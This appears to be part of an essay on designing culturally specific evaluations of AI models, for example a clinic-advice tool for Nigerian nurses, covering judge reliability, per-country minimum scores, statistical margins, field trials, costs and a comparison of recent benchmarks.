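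Human scoring is slow, so most developers will want to use a model judge for at least part of the work, but model judges can miss most violations. In *Pluralis*, a panel of model judges missed 61% to 68% of the violations that people had found on systems with few violations. Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain a violation, and the judge misses 65 of them but raises no false alarms. The judge is right 93.5% of the time but reports a violation rate of 3.5% instead of 10%.

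A model judge can also be reliable in one language but not in another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry body's guidance on testing for weapons and hacking risks, describes a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute in ten languages. Model judges disagreed with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. The Forum recommends checking a model judge separately for each language and cultural context. The check should include a random sample of the answers the judge passed, since reviewing only flagged answers won't reveal what it missed. Oh and colleagues add that a model judge may share the cultural assumptions of the model it scores, so the two can agree and both be wrong.

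### Allowing for general strength

A model may score low on the Nigerian tasks because it is weak everywhere. Its scores on the American tasks help testers check this, and a comparison with other models helps more. Testers can run 30 public models on a general test and on the Nigerian tasks, then work out the usual Nigerian score at each level of general strength. If models as strong as the new one average 60 on the Nigerian tasks with natural cues and the new one scores 45, the 15-point gap suggests a specific weakness. *Gold vs. Translation*, by Thellmann and colleagues, used similar controls.

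The adjusted score helps the developer find the cause of a problem. The release decision should depend on the unadjusted score, because models of equal strength might all be unfit for the clinic.

Educational testers check single questions for differential item functioning, which means that a question is harder for one group than for another among people of equal ability. Suppose nurses in Nigeria and Britain sit the same 60-question test in English. For each question, the testers divide the nurses into low and high scorers on the other 59. A quarter of the Nigerian nurses are low scorers, compared with three-quarters of the British ones, many of whom are newly qualified. The table gives the share who answered each of two questions correctly.

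| Question | Group | Low scorers | High scorers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nigerian nurses | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| A | British nurses | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| B | Nigerian nurses | 30% | 70% | 60% |
| B | British nurses | 50% | 90% | 60% |

On question A, British nurses score 20 points lower than Nigerian nurses overall, but nurses of equal ability score the same, so the question is fair to both groups. On question B, the two groups score the same overall, but Nigerian nurses score 20 points lower than British nurses of the same ability. Testers who compared only the overall scores would suspect question A and miss the problem with question B.

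The same check works for models. Testers can set the same task in a Nigerian clinic and a British one, then see whether models of equal general strength do worse on the Nigerian version. They need results from dozens of models to conclude much about any one task, so a developer with three candidate versions would also have to test public models.

The check can show that a question gives unusual results but not why. If Question B has a confusing translation, or assumes that the nurse can telephone a family doctor, the testers should rewrite it. But a question about a Nigerian health programme might be hard for models because they lack information about it, which is what the test is meant to detect. If testers deleted every question that the check flagged, they would remove much of the local content. The check also depends on the other questions being fair, because if all 60 favoured British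 nurses to the same degree, none would stand out.

### A minimum for each society

An average across countries can look acceptable even when a model fails in one of them. For example, a model that scores 90, 88, 85, 82 and 45 in five countries averages 78. Testers should report each country's score separately, and the developer should set a minimum score for each country before seeing the results.

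The minimum score has to allow for the margin of error. Suppose the minimum is 70 and the model scores 75. With 100 independent tasks, the true score could be as low as 66 or 67, so the result doesn't show that the model has passed. With 400 tasks, the lower end of the margin is just under 71, which is enough to show a pass.

A sensible minimum score depends on what help people have now. For the clinic tool, it could be the score of the doctors whom nurses currently phone, if those doctors may also ask questions before answering. Dangerous advice needs its own limit, because a tool with a good average score can still give a few answers that would kill someone. Even if testers find no dangerous answers in a test of only 100 independent tasks, the true rate could still be about 3%.

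*Benchmarking AI for low-resource contexts* (Pant, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Wadhwani AI, which develops AI for public health in India, recommends that developers publish the worst result for any group or site. This is a good rule, but the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be lower than the model's true score for that group or site. If a model's true score were 80 in each of 20 countries, with 100 tasks per country, the lowest result would typically be about 72 or 73. Testers should repeat the test with new tasks in the lowest-scoring countries before concluding that something is wrong there.

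If a model falls below the minimum in one country, the developer can still release it elsewhere. For that country, the developer can fix the model, limit its use or say plainly that it isn't ready. Pant and colleagues propose a one-page card for each system that ends with one of four recommendations: not ready, pilot only, constrained rollout or candidate for wide use.

### A small field trial

The last stage is a small trial with real users, because even tasks written by nurses leave out things nurses take for granted. Staff at perhaps ten clinics would use the tool under supervision for a month. A clinician who examines the same patients separately would judge the tool's advice, as the physicians did in Kano. Staff would also record each time they ignored the tool and why.

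Pant and colleagues describe AI systems in India that screened people for chronic lung disease by analysing their speech and coughs. The models' scores stayed stable in controlled tests, but at field sites, background noise, different microphones and operators' habits affected how usable and reliable the predictions were. They conclude that developers should test the whole system, including the device, the connection and what happens when something fails. In the case of the clinic tool, staff on a busy morning couldn't use even a perfect answer if it took four minutes to load.

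A trial this small mainly helps testers find problems that weren't on the original list and add them before a larger trial. It can't prove that the tool is safe, because even if 300 consultations produce no serious errors, the true rate could still be about 1%, or higher if errors cluster in particular clinics.

### Objections

These tests would be expensive. Suppose the test for one society has 400 tasks, each in three versions. A program can score most of the direct questions, but five people judge each answer to the other two versions, which makes 4,000 judgments. At six minutes each, the judgments take 400 hours. If finding and writing the tasks takes another 800 hours and local experts earn $25 an hour, the first model costs $30,000 to test and each later one costs $10,000. Testing the first model for fifty societies would cost $1.5 million.

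A large AI company could easily pay this, but most public bodies in poorer countries could not. Dias puts India's initial public funding for this kind of work at roughly $2 million, compared with $65 million for the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2025. Adapting an existing test isn't cheap either. When Indian researchers adapted a standard test of social bias that had no questions about caste, they had to review every template, hire people to check its relevance, translate the test into seven languages, verify the translations and devise new measures before they could test a model. The company that sells the model should therefore probably pay for the testing and let someone else choose the judges.

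No developer will fully test a model for thousands of language communities. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tiers, with full testing for some languages, basic testing for others and a minimum safety check for the rest. This is practical, but if developers choose the top tier by number of speakers, the communities that models serve worst may get the least testing. Developers should also consider likely harm when assigning tiers, and they should list the societies they haven't tested for, so that buyers there don't assume the model was found suitable.

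A country can contain many cultures, so a national score can mislead. A score for Nigeria, for example, combines results for traders in Lagos and herders in Sokoto. If a model scores 80 for a majority that makes up four-fifths of the sample and 40 for everyone else, the national figure is 72. But dividing the sample soon leaves too few tasks per group. Four hundred tasks split among eight groups give 50 for each, with a margin of error of about 14 points. It makes sense to separate only the groups that the people interviewed at the start said had different needs. For the clinic tool, distance to a hospital may matter more than ethnicity.

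More troubling, the test may reward stereotypes. A model can score well on Nigerian tasks by answering as if every Nigerian clinic were poor and every family consulted a grandmother, but then give bad advice to the private clinic in Abuja. The tasks without a local problem and those that break the pattern are meant to catch this. Testers can combine the results into one score by taking the percentage of real problems the model identified and subtracting the percentage of other tasks in which it raised a false alarm. A model that raises a local concern in every answer scores 0 (100 − 100). One that identifies 70% of the real problems and raises false alarms in 10% of the other tasks scores 60. This score doesn't correct for the judges' own stereotypes, which is another reason to include judges from different communities.

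Finally, developers may train their models on the new test, making the scores unreliable. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping test questions private and replacing them regularly, and warns that translated tests can leak indirectly when models train on the English originals. Testers could publish a third of the tasks as examples and have an independent body keep the rest private. If a model then scores 85 on the published tasks and 65 on equally difficult private ones, it has probably learned the examples.

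Some training to the test would be welcome, however, because nurses will benefit if developers read the list of problems and teach their models to ask what a clinic has in stock. Testers can check whether this training generalizes by including kinds of shortage, or whole countries, that appear in none of the published tasks.

### How current practice compares

*Pluralis* is the recent test closest to this design. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, announced in early 2026 that it would release a culturally specific benchmark that summer. *Pluralis* appeared in July and is evidently that benchmark, since it has the same leaders, partners and clock example. So far only a paper with early results is available, and Parrish and colleagues describe releasing the data as a future step. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* describes the wider programme, in which regional partners adapt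 the categories of harm to each place instead of translating them.

The table compares *Pluralis* and the Wadhwani AI white paper with the steps above.

| Step | Parrish and colleagues | Pant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Local people choose the problems | Yes | Not required |
| Native tasks | Local ideas, mostly written first in English | Recommend local test sets |
| Three versions of each task | No | No |
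| Several local judges | Three per answer, for a sample | Not specified |
| Control for general strength | Comparison with one reference model | No |
| Separate results | By country and language | Yes, including the worst group or site |
| Minimum standard | Grades relative to the reference model | Rules on what to report, but no pass mark |
| Field trial | No | Evidence from pilots where available |

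The two projects complement each other. *Pluralis* tests whether an answer suits local norms and laws but not whether it helps people do their jobs. Pant and colleagues focus on noise, cheap phones and poor connections, and say little about norms.

The early *Pluralis* results, which cover three unnamed models whose trained parameters are public, show why the missing steps matter. The model judges flagged 41% of one model's English answers for Pakistan as culturally inappropriate, yet the model received a grade of "Good" because the grade only measures how it compares with the reference model. The published figures also suggest that most scores for a country and language come from only 17 to 31 answers. The Pakistani figure fits 7 answers out of 17, which has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points either way. Parrish and colleagues call the grades preliminary and note that many span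 two or three bands once they allow for differences between the judges.

Comparing languages is more informative. The smallest model gave inappropriate answers to 33% of the Bangladeshi prompts in English and 95% in Bengali. For Singapore, the figures were 25% in English and 100% in Tamil. The prompts were translations of each other, so missing knowledge of local norms can't explain gaps this large. Much of the difference probably came from weaker language ability, since about a fifth of all the models' answers in Bengali, Malay and Singaporean Tamil were badly ungrammatical, compared with less than 1% of their English answers for the same two countries.

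Governments have begun to run their own tests. In 2025 Singapore organised an exercise across nine Asian countries, using a list of biases specific to the region. The Frontier Model Forum reports that more than 350 participants got the models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), participants succeeded more often in those languages than in English. Because they were trying to make the models fail, the results show which stereotypes the models can produce but not how often ordinary users encounter them.

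Developers' own practice before release is harder to judge. They describe their tests in system cards, the reports published with new models. Oh and colleagues observe that GPT-4's card, from 2023, framed safety mainly in Western categories such as race and gender. The larger companies have since paid more attention: OpenAI has built IndQA with Indian experts, and staff from Google DeepMind and Microsoft lead the *Pluralis* project. But the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, acknowledges that safety training is still rarely done in languages other than English, and then only in a handful of widely used ones. Its statement concerns safety more than the usefulness of models' advice.

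At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, companies publicly committed to "strengthening multilingual and contextual evaluations", in the Indian minister's words, so that AI works across languages, cultures and real uses, especially in the Global South (Rediff, *AI Impact Commitments in New Delhi*). Their other commitment was to share anonymised evidence about how people use AI. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere among the signatories, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes the summit as the first in its series to take place in the Global South.

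The commitments are voluntary, and sources disagree about how strong they are. Bhatia and colleagues call the second one a clear though nonbinding requirement to test models in many languages, while the Frontier Model Forum says only that the signatories recognise the need to develop such tests. As the minister worded the promise, a company could keep it by adding another translated exam.

Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish detailed results regularly and to tell the communities they consulted what changed as a result. They also want outsiders to test models independently, because some companies choose which researchers get access to their models. A company could publish its scores for each country and each version of the tasks, with margins of error, while the independent body that holds the tasks keeps them secret.
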